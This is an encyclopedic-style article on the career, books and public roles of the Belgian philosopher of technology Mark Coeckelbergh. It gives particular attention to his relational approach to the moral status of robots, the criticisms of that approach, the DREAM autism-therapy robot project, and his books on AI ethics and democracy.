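# Mark Coeckelbergh: career, books and public roles of a philosopher of technology

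## Education, university posts and honors

Mark Coeckelbergh, born in Leuven in 1975, is a Belgian philosopher of technology who has held the chair of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna since December 2015. Philosophy of technology studies what technology is, how it shapes people and societies, and how we should judge it. He writes mostly about robots and artificial intelligence, which he took up fairly late, after a first degree in political science, a dissertation on autonomy and several years of work on how engineers and doctors make moral decisions.

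### Studies and the thesis on autonomy

*Mark Coeckelbergh*, a University of Vienna CV from about 2018, is the fullest dated record of his early career. It lists a degree in political science from Leuven (1997), a master's in social philosophy from the University of East Anglia (1999) and a PhD in philosophy from Birmingham (2003). His first book, *Liberation and Passion*, on human freedom, came out in 2002, the year before his PhD.

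In his thesis, Coeckelbergh asked what we want when we want to be autonomous. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had given an influential answer. Roughly, a person is autonomous when the desires that move him are the ones he wants to be moved by. A smoker who lights up because of a craving he wishes he didn't have is therefore not autonomous. This account doesn't require the desires to be good, or assume a soul, a God or an order of values outside the person. In *The Metaphysics of Autonomy*, the book that kept the thesis's main title, Coeckelbergh (2004) argues that value-neutral accounts with so few metaphysical assumptions face a serious problem, and he turns to Plato and Augustine for what they lack, a direction for self-mastery. For Plato, a person governs himself when reason, which can know the good, rules over appetite. For Augustine, the will is free when it turns toward God.

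In the second half of the book, Coeckelbergh tries other solutions: Sartre's existentialism, with its groundless choice, then Frankfurt, then the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, and finally Kant's *Groundwork*. He concludes that the dominant modern ideal of autonomy cannot be coherent without a demanding metaphysics. A reader who is unwilling to accept that metaphysics can take the same argument as a reason to give up the ideal.

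While still writing his thesis, Coeckelbergh worked on engineering ethics, first as a research officer in the mechanical engineering department at the University of Bath in 2001 and 2002, and then in 2003 as a researcher at the University of Liège and at SCK-CEN, the Belgian nuclear research centre in Mol. In a 2006 article, *Regulation or Responsibility?*, he compared imposing outside rules on engineers with relying on their own sense of responsibility, and argued that engineers most needed moral imagination, the ability to picture what a design might do and to whom.

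### Maastricht and the neonatal ward

He applied that idea to medicine at Maastricht University, where he was a lecturer from 2003 to 2006. There he worked with Jessica Mesman, a scholar of science and technology studies. During the 1990s, she had observed how staff in neonatal intensive care units in the Netherlands and the United States decided whether to continue treating very premature babies. In *With Hope and Imagination*, Coeckelbergh and Mesman (2006) used her material to examine the role of imagination in such decisions.

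Their main case is a girl they call Esther, whose mother fell dangerously ill six months into the pregnancy. Medication would save the mother, but the child would die in the womb. A caesarean would also save the mother, and the child would go to intensive care at 25 weeks. The neonatologist roughly estimated a 10 percent chance that the baby would be fine, an 80 percent chance that she would survive with severe handicaps, and a 10 percent chance that she would die. Both parents wanted the caesarean, but they imagined different things. The father saw a chance in those figures and wanted to take it. The mother, listening to the heart monitor as the beat slowed and at times vanished, pictured a dead child inside her.

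After the birth, scans showed severe bleeding on both sides of Esther's brain. The hospital's general rule was to withhold or withdraw treatment from babies likely to survive only with severe handicaps, and the hard part was deciding whether the rule applied to Esther. At the staff meeting, a neonatologist who was not treating her played devil's advocate and asked for more tests, including a radiologist's written report, which would have taken two weeks. The doctors settled on a quick look by a radiologist and a word with the paediatric neurologist, both of whom confirmed the prognosis. The parents agreed to stop treatment, the staff took Esther off the respirator, and she died.

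Coeckelbergh and Mesman conclude that imagination helps to connect a person's image of themselves as someone who can live with the decision, the differing views of the people involved, the past and future of the case, and the several kinds of knowledge that bear on it. They also show that imagination can do harm. Tom, another premature baby, seemed to improve after the staff had stopped active treatment. His parents and some of the nurses began to imagine a recovery, but the doctors looked at the X-rays of his lungs and did not, and this led to conflict between them. Coeckelbergh and Mesman therefore consider imagination morally neutral, and they hold that neither imagination nor principles are enough for a right decision.

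The article's weak point is how broadly it uses the word "imagination", which covers prognosis, empathy, compromise in a meeting and the pangs of conscience afterwards. A skeptic could describe the staff meeting as ordinary bargaining under time pressure. Coeckelbergh and Mesman partly concede this in a footnote, where they wonder whether the uses share a central meaning or only a family resemblance. The article was part of a larger project of Coeckelbergh's, and his book *Imagination and Principles*, on imagination in moral reasoning, followed in 2007. The Dutch Society for Bioethics gave him and Mesman its prize the same year.

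### Twente and De Montfort

In 2007 he moved to the University of Twente as assistant professor of philosophy, and he stayed until 2014. He began working on robots there. In articles from these years he asked whether a robot's appearance matters morally, whether emotional robots deceive people, and whether we can trust robots. He also wrote his 2012 book on moral status, *Growing Moral Relations*, at Twente. From 2012 to 2014 he was managing director of the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, which Twente ran jointly with the other two Dutch technical universities.

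De Montfort University in Leicester made him a full professor in 2014, with the title Professor of Technology and Social Responsibility. He went part-time there on 1 December 2015, the day he started in Vienna, and kept the Leicester post until 2019.

### The DREAM project

At De Montfort, Coeckelbergh also worked on DREAM, a project on robot-enhanced therapy for children with autism, funded by the European Commission. It began in March 2014 and was planned to last 54 months. (The University of Vienna CV mistakenly describes it as a project on robots for the elderly.) DREAM brought together psychologists, roboticists and ethicists, and it is the best-documented example of his research alongside engineers.

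The robot was NAO, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall with a simplified face. In sessions in Cluj, Romania, it practised three social skills with the children. For turn-taking, child and robot sorted pictures on a touchscreen, such as happy and sad faces, into categories. For joint attention, the robot looked at one of two objects on a table, sometimes also pointing or speaking, and the child had to look at the same object. For imitation, the child copied the robot's movements, first with real objects such as a toy car or a cup, then with a wooden cylinder standing in for them, then with no object. Most earlier studies had relied on a hidden human operator. DREAM's engineers wanted what the project called supervised autonomy, in which the robot would detect the child's behavior through cameras and sensors and propose its next action, which the therapist could overrule before the robot carried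 it out.

Coeckelbergh worked with Kathleen Richardson and Kutoma Wakunuma, also of De Montfort, on the ethics of using robots in therapy for children with autism spectrum disorder (ASD). In *dream project*, Coeckelbergh wrote that the central difficulty is that the more autonomous the robot is, the less control the therapist and parents have, and the harder it is to say who is responsible for what the robot does. Another question was whether parents would leave a child in the robot's care. In *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD*, Richardson and Coeckelbergh (2017) reject the idea that an expert can settle such questions alone, so the team asked people for their views.

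Their survey ran online in English, Romanian and Dutch, with a one-minute video to explain what a social robot is. The team was after parents and therapists in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England, and recruited through autism organizations, blogs, Facebook and lists of people from earlier studies. It drew 416 respondents, 22 of whom left incomplete answers and dropped out of the analysis. These are the shares who found each use or design ethically acceptable:

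| Use or design | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Robots in therapy for children with autism | 85% |
| Robot monitors progress and helps with diagnosis | 84% |
| Robot records and stores information about the child | 78% |
| Robot looks like an animal | 74% |
| Robot looks like an object | 66% |
| Robot looks like an imaginary creature | 63% |
| Robot looks like a human | 55% |
| Child comes to see the robot as a friend | 43% |
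| Child becomes attached to the robot | 40% |

Forty-four percent of respondents opposed replacing therapists with robots, and 84 percent were content for a robot to support the work between therapist and child. Richardson and Coeckelbergh conclude that therapists should stay in the room and in charge, that robots should have supervised autonomy at most, and that designers should take particular care over replacement, appearance and attachment.

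Only 23 percent of the respondents were parents of children with autism and 17 percent were therapists or teachers, so most of the sample was neither. The white book nevertheless compares its results with a Europe-wide poll and infers that "the autism community" is far more positive about robots in healthcare than the general public. A second article on the same survey weakens that inference. In it, Peca, Costescu and colleagues (2016), including Coeckelbergh, report that young people, women and the highly educated were overrepresented, and that parents were less accepting than respondents with no involvement in autism, though still favorable on the whole. The main recommendation also suited the project's engineers, who were already building supervised autonomy. The findings on appearance were less convenient for them, because NAO is a humanoid and respondents liked the human shape least.

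The interviews went into more depth with fewer people: four parents in Romania whose children were receiving the robot therapy, eight parents in England, two children with autism and a few professionals. The team repeatedly tried to reach speech and language therapists but could not interview any. This work led the ethics team to disagree with a premise of the therapy, the theory that autistic children prefer things to people. In *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism (DREAM)* (Richardson, Coeckelbergh, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2018), which traces how the project's ethics developed, the team starts instead from autistic children's strong attachments to the people who care for them and their liking for animals, physical activity and artistic play. Some parents suspected that robots appealed because they need less labor.

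The project's clinical trial of the therapy had recruited 27 children by 2019. Those who practised with the robot and those who practised with a human both improved, with no significant difference between the groups. With so few children, this is weak evidence that the two work equally well.

### Vienna, Prague and Uppsala

Coeckelbergh announced the Vienna chair on his website, giving 1 December 2015 as its start date. He also served as vice dean of Vienna's Faculty of Philosophy and Education, but the university's pages give conflicting dates. His staff page gives his term as "until 2020", while his entry in the university's historical record has a table of offices that lists the academic years 2020/21 to 2021/22. The biographical text under that table also gives "until 2020", probably because someone copied it from the staff page. The table is more reliable because it is the formal record.

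Coeckelbergh took up two more posts in 2022 and 2023, announcing both as guest professorships alongside his Vienna chair. One is an ERA Chair, an EU-funded position for building up a research group, at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, where his task was to help set up a Center of Environmental and Technology Ethics. The other was at Uppsala University with WASP-HS, a Swedish research program on AI and society, for a project called AI Design Futures with Amanda Lagerkvist, Magnus Strand and Virginia Dignum. In *Bio*, the 2026 profile on his website, he lists his leadership of the Prague center as current and Uppsala as an earlier post. He also holds an AI chair in Circle U., an alliance of European universities.

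### President of the Society for Philosophy and Technology

The Society for Philosophy and Technology (SPT), founded in 1976, is the field's international scholarly society. It elects a president every two years, and its main events are biennial conferences. Coeckelbergh became vice-president and president-elect in 2016, and announced his inauguration as president in June 2017 (Coeckelbergh, 2017). Pieter Vermaas succeeded him on 22 May 2019 at the society's conference at Texas A&M University (TU Delft, *Pieter Vermaas President of the Society for Philosophy and Technology*, 2019).

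The Society for Philosophy and Technology's *SPT History* lists presidents by name and year but doesn't describe their work, so what Coeckelbergh did as president is hard to establish. In those years he also organized Robophilosophy 2018 in Vienna, part of a conference series on the philosophy of social robots that is separate from the society. He ran a workshop on Wittgenstein and technology in 2017 and co-edited a special issue on the same subject in 2018 for *Techné*, the society's journal.

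### Prizes, nominations and citations

Coeckelbergh has won at least three prizes. He shared the Dutch bioethics prize with Mesman in 2007. At NewFriends 2015, a conference on social robots, he won a best paper award for a paper on the ethics of robot therapy for children with autism. The third prize came from the Society for Ethics and Politics in Artificial Intelligence (SEPAI), in Milan. He dates it to 11 November without giving the year, but it was probably no earlier than 2024, because the announcement appears above the news of his 2024 book on a page that runs from newest to oldest.

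Coeckelbergh was nominated for the World Technology Awards, which some of his profiles mention. The Vienna CV and the European Forum Alpbach's *Mark Coeckelbergh* both list nominations in the ethics category for 2014 and 2015 and a place among the finalists in 2017, while the Vienna staff page mentions only 2017. His Coeckelbergh homepage correctly lists the 2017 result under "Nominations". The two CVs differ on a 2014 teaching award at Twente. The Alpbach CV says the student society voted him best lecturer of the master's program in philosophy of technology, while the Vienna CV says it nominated him. Both list him as a nominee for the university-wide prize. In 2017 the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* also included him in a list of fifty Belgian tech pioneers.

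His 2026 profile lists an h-index of 70, meaning 70 publications with at least 70 citations each. Google Scholar listed 65 in January 2026. Both are high for a philosopher, though he also publishes in robotics and computing journals, where papers collect citations faster.

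## The 2012 book on moral status and the work with David Gunkel

Coeckelbergh's reputation in robot ethics rests largely on a book about moral status that he wrote at Twente. A being has moral status, or moral standing, if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a hammer doesn't. In *Growing Moral Relations*, Coeckelbergh (2012) asks what moral status we should give to chimpanzees and artificially intelligent robots, but spends most of the book on the prior question of how people come to give any being moral status at all.

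### The properties approach

Philosophers usually settle such cases by looking for a property. Peter Singer, the utilitarian author of *Animal Liberation*, looks for the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, asked whether a creature is the "subject of a life", with wants and memories of its own. They disagree about the property but follow the same procedure, which Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach:

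1. Any being with a certain property, P, has a certain moral status, S.
2. This particular being, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

The biologist and ethicist Jac Swart (2013), in a review of the book, illustrates this reasoning with his dog Bobby. Sentience gives a being a right to care, and Bobby is a mammal and therefore sentient, so Bobby has a right to care.

Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. He questions how anyone knows that P is the property that counts, since philosophers have proposed reason, speech, consciousness and suffering at various times, and people were just as sure of themselves when they denied slaves any standing. He also questions how anyone could know that another being has P. Most of the candidates are inner states, but we see only behavior, and an engineer could build a robot that produces the behavior without the state.

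Neither objection is decisive. Disagreement about which property counts doesn't show that none does, and Swart complains that Coeckelbergh dismisses existing theories' answers without examining them. The doubt about other minds is serious only if we need certainty, and people act on probable beliefs about pain all the time. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that even a high probability of sentience could give an AI system moral status. Coeckelbergh partly conceded the point about certainty in *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013). There he accepts a remark by Steve Torrance, who works on machine consciousness, that the demand for certainty is itself Cartesian and so belongs to the tradition the 2012 book was meant to leave behind.

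His two other complaints hold up better. The first is that to sort beings by a checklist, a philosopher has to stand back from them and reduce them to the relevant features, which Coeckelbergh thinks is already a way of treating them, sometimes a violent one. The second concerns people's experience of robots. Elderly people who live with Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet, though they usually know it is a machine. On the properties approach they are making a mistake, but Coeckelbergh wants an account that makes sense of what they do. He had sketched one two years before the book, in *Robot Rights?* (2010), where he proposed to drop the requirement of certain knowledge about a robot's real features and start from its features as people experience them when they deal with it.

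### Relations, appearances and forms of life

David Gunkel, an American philosopher at Northern Illinois University who later became Coeckelbergh's closest collaborator, reviewed the book for *Ethics and Information Technology*. Gunkel (2013) sums up the book's alternative as relational, phenomenological and transcendental.

Coeckelbergh's approach is relational because he locates moral status in the relations between beings, not inside them. He considers versions of this idea from ecological philosophy, Marxism and the sociologist Bruno Latour, and finds most of them inadequate. His view is closest to that of the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who describes every creature as a node in a field of relationships and thinks we can understand it only through its growth within that field. A particular animal has a place in an ecosystem, a history with other animals and perhaps with people, and habits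 tied to a certain place. Coeckelbergh thinks we already do the animal an injustice if we define its moral standing without considering all this.

Relations could become one more item on the checklist. If a philosopher could list a robot's relations and determine its moral status from them, the old doubts would return, since someone would have to know which relations count and whether the robot has them. Coeckelbergh therefore adds phenomenology, the study of things as people experience them. He is most interested in the relation between the being and the person judging it, and writes that what matters morally is how the entity appears. In his view, nobody first meets a bare object and then adds an appearance to it. A robot can appear as a "machine" or a "companion", and he gives neither automatic priority.

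Kant used "transcendental" to describe an inquiry into what must already be in place for something to be possible. Coeckelbergh asks what must be in place before anyone can ascribe a moral status, and he spends much of the book's second, longer part listing these conditions. Language comes first, because a speaker who calls something "it" rather than "she" has already partly decided its moral status. Then come ways of living together, human bodies, tools and technologies, religion, and the way a society has divided up its land. He calls the whole a "form of life", a term from Wittgenstein. In a nursing home, a resident's relation to her robot depends partly on whether the staff encourage it or find it embarrassing. On an industrial farm, the buildings and the accounts present a pig as raw material before any worker has formed a view of it.

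If ascriptions of moral status depend on a form of life, no philosopher can change them by argument alone. Moral relations have to grow, which is where the book gets its title. This is a rather conservative result for a book with such radical premises. It also explains why Coeckelbergh makes no claim in his 2013 article on machines about whether robots have moral status.

### The kicked robot dog

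In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, a robotics company that Google then owned, posted a video of Spot, a 160-pound, four-legged robot. CNN's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) describes employees smiling as they kicked the machine and it caught its balance. The company wanted to show how hard Spot was to knock over, but many viewers felt sorry for it. In *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel quote some of their tweets and a statement from the animal rights group PETA. PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over Spot, but that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

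On the properties approach, if the relevant property is the capacity to feel pain, nobody wronged Spot by kicking it, because Spot can't feel pain. The roboticist Noel Sharkey reasoned this way when CNN asked him about it, according to Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015). He said that kicking the robot would be unethical only if it could feel pain, and that people read animal qualities into anything built to look like an animal. He added that many philosophers who thought animals were clockwork had still urged kindness to them.

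Coeckelbergh noted on his website that March that CNN had quoted him in the same story. He set out his position at length three years later. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) opens with Spot and applies the standard moral theories to it. No moral rule forbids kicking a robot, and the kick has no bad consequences for the robot because it feels nothing. Kant's view provides a better basis for objecting. He held that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the humane qualities he owes to other people. A virtue ethicist can similarly argue that kicking Spot is bad for the kicker's character, even if he never goes on to kick a person. Coeckelbergh thinks this is probably the strongest of the usual arguments, and he notes that it doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about whether violent games make people violent. But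 it gives a reason to care about the kicker's character, not about Spot.

One could instead use a lower standard and grant moral status to any machine that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable enough, as the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did for moral agency. Coeckelbergh replies that most people would still say such a machine feels nothing.

His own answer starts from the viewers, who saw something dog-like stagger and responded before they had any theory about it. The people who told them it was only a machine were also speaking from a relation to Spot, a distant one that draws heavily on the language of science. He cites experiments by Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots. She asked people to smash small toy robots called Hexbugs and found that they hesitated more when she had given the toy a name and a story. So the way people talk about a robot affects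 how they treat it. Küster and colleagues later studied reactions to Spot itself by showing each of 160 people one of five videos. Four showed Spot or the humanoid robot Atlas, either harmed or left alone, and the fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Unexpectedly human-like abilities seemed to do more than looks to make viewers see a mind in the robot, while looks may have done more to make them feel compassion for it.

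All of this is evidence about how people treat robots, and Coeckelbergh is clear that it doesn't show how they should treat them. His advice on that is modest. He says we should be less certain, take our time, and perhaps respond with care "just in case the suffering is real". That last reason is odd coming from him, because it makes sense only if real suffering matters whether or not anyone perceives it, which is Singer's view. The article doesn't decide whether it is wrong to kick Spot, but it gives reasons for hesitating.

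### From two reviews to a joint book

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's partnership began with reviews of each other's books. In 2012 Gunkel published *The Machine Question*, on whether machines could be moral agents or could have a claim on us, and Coeckelbergh reviewed it the same year. Gunkel reviewed *Growing Moral Relations* in 2013 and called it "a real game changer". His only criticism was that Coeckelbergh had left out Emmanuel Levinas.

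The French philosopher Levinas held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. In his view, another person's face makes a demand on us, and we have to respond before we have worked out what sort of being is in front of us. Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel wants to extend the idea to animals and machines, and asks whether a robot could have a face in this sense.

Coeckelbergh took up the suggestion within months, with reservations. He agreed that Levinas should not have stopped at humans, but thought that a meeting between an "I" and a "you" is too small a unit, because language, technology and the rest of a form of life have already shaped both parties. He wrote "Personally, I doubt it" about whether robots could ever be others in the full sense, and he thought that questions about animals were more urgent. He also objected to Gunkel's talk of deciding who belongs to the moral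 community, arguing that nobody can decide or declare such a thing because it has to grow.

In *Facing Animals* (2014), Coeckelbergh and Gunkel replace the question of which properties an animal has with the question of what allows it to appear as a "who", and examine how industrial farming prevents this. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025), they present a common position and describe where they differ. Gunkel still starts from otherness and argues that the roles robots and AI systems play in society should settle their moral and legal standing. Coeckelbergh starts from language and puts less weight on the standing of machines.

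Since 2023 Coeckelbergh has argued that speakers help to create moral status by declaring it, much as an official creates a marriage by pronouncing it. This seems to conflict with his claim ten years earlier that nobody can declare moral standing. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that a declaration works only where a form of life already gives it force. Even so, the newer view brings him closer to Gunkel.

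Also in 2025, the two published *Communicative AI*, a book on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Can there be relations without things?

Ted Benton, a sociologist at the University of Essex, made the most searching early criticism of the book in a review for *Environmental Values*. Coeckelbergh had praised Benton, and the book discusses his work on humans and animals at length. Benton argues that a purely relational view is incoherent, because a relation requires things that are related. Those things may change as their relations change, but they have to remain the same things. A person can have one sort of relation with a dog and a different sort with a grasshopper, partly because of what dogs and grasshoppers are like.

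Benton also makes the moral argument that someone who wants to treat a creature well should try to find out how it sees the world and what harms or comforts it. This takes patient observation and sometimes experiment. Benton sees such inquiry as an ordinary part of living with animals, whereas Coeckelbergh associates it with distance.

Coeckelbergh's 2013 article doesn't mention Benton, but it contains material for a reply. He says there that he is describing how beings come to matter to us, not offering a new theory of what exists. For that purpose he need not settle the old dispute over relations between the philosophers Russell and Bradley, on which Benton draws. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, provided he also gives up the book's claim that relations are "prior" to the things they relate.

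His answer to the moral point is weaker. He argues that once we have a relation to another being, the question of what we know about it becomes obsolete, because we already know it, mostly tacitly. But a farmer who has kept hens for thirty years can know them well in this tacit way and still be wrong about what hurts them. The farmer would need Benton's patient observation to find out. Coeckelbergh himself relies on such facts when he suggests that robots may not be able to be true companions because they aren't vulnerable as we are, since vulnerability seems to be a property.

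### The charge of relativism

If moral status depends on relations, it seems to vary with them. The philosophers Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have raised this worry, and Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, gives a good example. American soldiers held a funeral for Boomer, a military robot, and awarded it two medals. Their relation to Boomer gave them a reason to honor it, but on the relational view, a stranger who had never heard of Boomer had no such reason. Barrow concludes that relationalism gives no guidance on what to do when two people's relations to the same being conflict.

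Coeckelbergh replies that once people have established moral status together, it becomes a social fact and so has some stability. A banknote doesn't lose its value because one shopkeeper dislikes the design. In the same way, a community's language and practices limit what anyone in it can sensibly say about who matters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that relativism can mean that people have to set their standards together and keep renewing them, rather than that they have none. Both philosophers prefer to call this pluralism.

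The reply answers the worry that each person could make up his own morality. It even helps with Boomer, since an army could make the honors official. It doesn't help when the social fact is itself unjust, as with the low status of slaves, which was extremely stable in the societies that kept them. According to the joint chapter, the relational approach can expose the power behind such arrangements, and it probably can. But showing who had the power to assign a status doesn't show that they assigned it wrongly. The obvious further argument is that the slaves suffered and had lives of their own, but that is an argument from properties. Coeckelbergh insists that some ascriptions of status are better than others, but he offers no standard for telling which.

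### Properties by the back door

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian scholar of technology, argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021) that relationalism is an unacknowledged version of the properties approach, because how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. The article appeared in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection Coeckelbergh and Gunkel edited with Anne Gerdes. Abootaleb Safdari makes a similar charge against Coeckelbergh in particular, whose version of relationalism he calls superficial. Sven Nyholm grants that people usually respond to others first and attribute minds to them afterwards, but he denies that this makes minds irrelevant to how we should treat them.

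Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties. In their view, properties count as they appear to us within a relation, a formulation that goes back to Coeckelbergh's 2010 article. People take a being into their circle and then find in it the qualities that justify including it. They argue that, since we only meet things as they appear to us, one could just as well call the properties approach a disguised form of relationalism.

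This refutes the charge that they have contradicted themselves, but it doesn't answer Nyholm, who had already conceded the order of events and was asking about justification. Appearances can also mislead in both directions. A fish in pain may show few signs that people recognize, while an engineer can make a robot whimper even if it feels nothing. Someone has to correct these first impressions by finding out more about the fish and the robot.

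Sætra also denies the claim by relationalism's defenders that it moves humans out of the center. He distinguishes the view that only humans matter from the view that things matter insofar as humans value them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the first view, but on their approach a robot has standing only if it matters to some human. Barrow makes the same complaint and points out that Coeckelbergh made it first, against Gunkel, in his 2012 review. Coeckelbergh accepts that humans ascribe moral standing and that human language shapes the result, so the joint chapter's claim to avoid anthropocentric bias is too strong.

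The dispute continues. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends a return to properties such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness. Critics need not go that far. Swart had suggested in his review that relations should complement properties, not replace them. He asked how anyone could morally distinguish keeping tamed lions in a circus from keeping dogs there without pointing to their different biology.

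## The books, from technology and language to the politics of AI

Coeckelbergh lists 22 books that he published between 2002 and 2026, three of them with co-authors. Thirteen have come out since 2019, and about half of those are introductions for students or general readers.

| Year | Title | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *Liberation and Passion* | What does passion have to do with human freedom? |
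| 2004 | *The Metaphysics of Autonomy* | What must we believe about the world to call a person autonomous? |
| 2007 | *Imagination and Principles* | What does imagination add to moral reasoning? |
| 2012 | *Growing Moral Relations* | How do beings come to have moral status? |
| 2013 | *Human Being @ Risk* | How does technology change the ways we are vulnerable? |
| 2015 | *Environmental Skill* | Can environmental ethics do without a romantic view of nature? |
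| 2015 | *Money Machines* | Does electronic finance distance people from what their money does? |
| 2017 | *New Romantic Cyborgs* | How romantic is information technology? |
| 2017 | *Using Words and Things* | How are language and technology connected? |
| 2019 | *Moved by Machines* | What can the performing arts teach us about technology? |
| 2019 | *Introduction to Philosophy of Technology* | What are the field's main theories? |
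| 2020 | *AI Ethics* | Which ethical problems does AI raise? |
| 2020 | *Narrative and Technology Ethics* (with Wessel Reijers) | Do technologies organize life as stories do? |
| 2021 | *Green Leviathan* | What becomes of freedom under climate change and AI? |
| 2022 | *The Political Philosophy of AI* | Which political questions does AI raise? |
| 2022 | *Self-Improvement* | Why do we keep trying to improve ourselves, now with AI? |
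| 2022 | *Robot Ethics* | What do we owe robots, and who answers for what they do? |
| 2023 | *Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence* | How do digital technologies shape the time we share? |
| 2024 | *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It* | How does AI harm democracy, and could it help? |
| 2025 | *Communicative AI* (with David Gunkel) | How should we understand large language models? |
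| 2025 | *Introduction to the Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (with Reijers and Mark Thomas Young) | How should we judge technologies that are still new? |
| 2026 | *Artificial Religion* | How has religion shaped Western thinking about AI? |

### Romanticism, language and performance

In *Growing Moral Relations*, Coeckelbergh argued that language and habit shape how a robot appears to people before they reason about it. Over the next seven years he extended this idea to technology in general. In *New Romantic Cyborgs* he argues that digital devices, which seem purely rational, also serve romantic longings for wonder and escape. *Using Words and Things* is about language, which he thinks philosophers of technology neglected while they studied artifacts. *Moved by Machines* takes its metaphors from dance, theatre, music and stage magic. For example, a robot that seems to have feelings can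 be seen as a magic trick, which its designer performs for an audience that may half know how it works. The ethics of the robot then depends partly on what the designer and audience are doing together. Such metaphors can reveal things a philosopher of artifacts would miss, but they are hard to test, and someone who dislikes one can usually find another that fits about as well.

With Wessel Reijers, Coeckelbergh tried to explain more exactly how technologies shape social life. In *Narrative technologies*, Coeckelbergh and Reijers (2016) start from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that a plot joins otherwise largely unrelated characters and events into a whole. They claim that technologies can do this too. Their example in *Blockchain as a Narrative Technology* (Reijers and Coeckelbergh, 2016) is the blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that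 no bank has to vouch for it. Programmers write the plot for its users in advance by deciding who can take part, what counts as a transaction and how one transaction follows another. In a "smart contract", a program also carries out the next step itself, for instance by releasing a payment once a condition is met.

Reijers and Coeckelbergh deliberately avoid starting from principles such as justice or autonomy. This helps them describe how a blockchain rearranges people's dealings with each other, but readers can't tell from the description whether the new arrangement is fair. In their 2020 book, they draw on virtue ethics and other sources to build an ethics on the narrative account.

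### AI Ethics (2020)

Coeckelbergh wrote *AI Ethics* (2020) for readers with no training in philosophy or computing. It is his most translated book. Eight translations had appeared by 2026, and his website lists three more as forthcoming, in Armenian, Turkish and Arabic.

The second chapter is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. Coeckelbergh links the fear of it to a long line of stories about creations that escape their makers, such as the Golem and Frankenstein's monster. He connects the hope that technology will free us from our bodies and from death to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, to Plato and to the Gnostics, ancient religious thinkers who wanted to escape the material world. He thinks that human-level general AI is possible in theory but far off, and that these fears and hopes distract people from the risks AI already poses.

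Most of the book is about those nearer problems, such as responsibility. Following Aristotle, Coeckelbergh holds people responsible only for what they controlled and only if they knew what they were doing. Someone in a partly automated car that crashes may meet neither condition, because the car was steering and they didn't know it could behave that way. The people who designed the car, supplied its data and sold it each contributed something, as did several pieces of software. He therefore adds a problem of "many things" to the familiar problem of "many hands". He then asks what kind of explanation of a machine's decision would be good enough, and for whom. In the last chapter he wonders whether AI ethics deserves so much attention while climate change, poverty and lack of clean water remain unsolved.

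The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio (2021), reviewing the book for *Science and Engineering Ethics*, liked the chapter on superintelligence best. He found the chapters on present problems compressed, and he complained that Coeckelbergh mentions the power of big technology companies without explaining that it comes from their control of personal data. Ivan Koniar (2025), reviewing the Czech translation, grew tired of the questions Coeckelbergh raises but leaves open. He notes, for example, that Coeckelbergh calls for a theory of justice for AI but hardly indicates what it would contain. These complaints are fair, though an introduction can leave more open than a treatise. The power of technology companies became a main subject of Coeckelbergh's later books.

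### Why AI Undermines Democracy (2024)

In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It* (2024), Coeckelbergh rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool whose effects depend only on the user. He borrows Plato's image of the ruler as a ship's steersman and writes that we hoped to steer with the new technologies. Instead, he says, "We do not steer but we are steered", and at worst we are the rowers, supplying the data from which others profit. Justin Ahn (2025), who quotes the passage in his review, thinks the book's most lasting contribution is its account of how AI affects people's beliefs.

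That account depends on epistemic agency, a person's capacity to form and revise their own beliefs. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) sets out the argument in most detail. A citizen who votes or joins a debate acts on political beliefs. If somebody else controls those beliefs, the vote no longer expresses what the citizen thinks, even if nobody interfered at the ballot box. Democracy therefore needs epistemic agency, both in its "thin" form, in which people mainly vote, and even more in the "thick" form Coeckelbergh prefers, in which they also deliberate together. He then describes three ways AI can weaken epistemic agency.

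People can use AI to manipulate beliefs deliberately. Coeckelbergh's example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of Facebook users. By his account, Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign used the data to target voters by personality type, with AI sorting the voters and automatically testing thousands of versions of an advertisement. Even a voter who saw only true advertisements could end up with a belief that someone had engineered using knowledge the voter didn't have.

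AI also changes the kind of knowledge people get. Search engines and recommendation systems offer correlations, which are easy to take in, while finding causes takes work. Coeckelbergh adapts a thought experiment about Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and later learns that science doesn't support their beliefs. Suppose an AI system gives her accurate statistics showing that white people are more successful in her society. She is still free to change her mind, but he suspects the statistics will make that harder.

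The third danger is the epistemic bubble, in which people rarely see opposing views because an algorithm shows them things similar to what they liked before. This can happen without anyone intending it. People in a bubble may never learn that a better view exists, and because everyone around them agrees, they are rarely prompted to revise their own.

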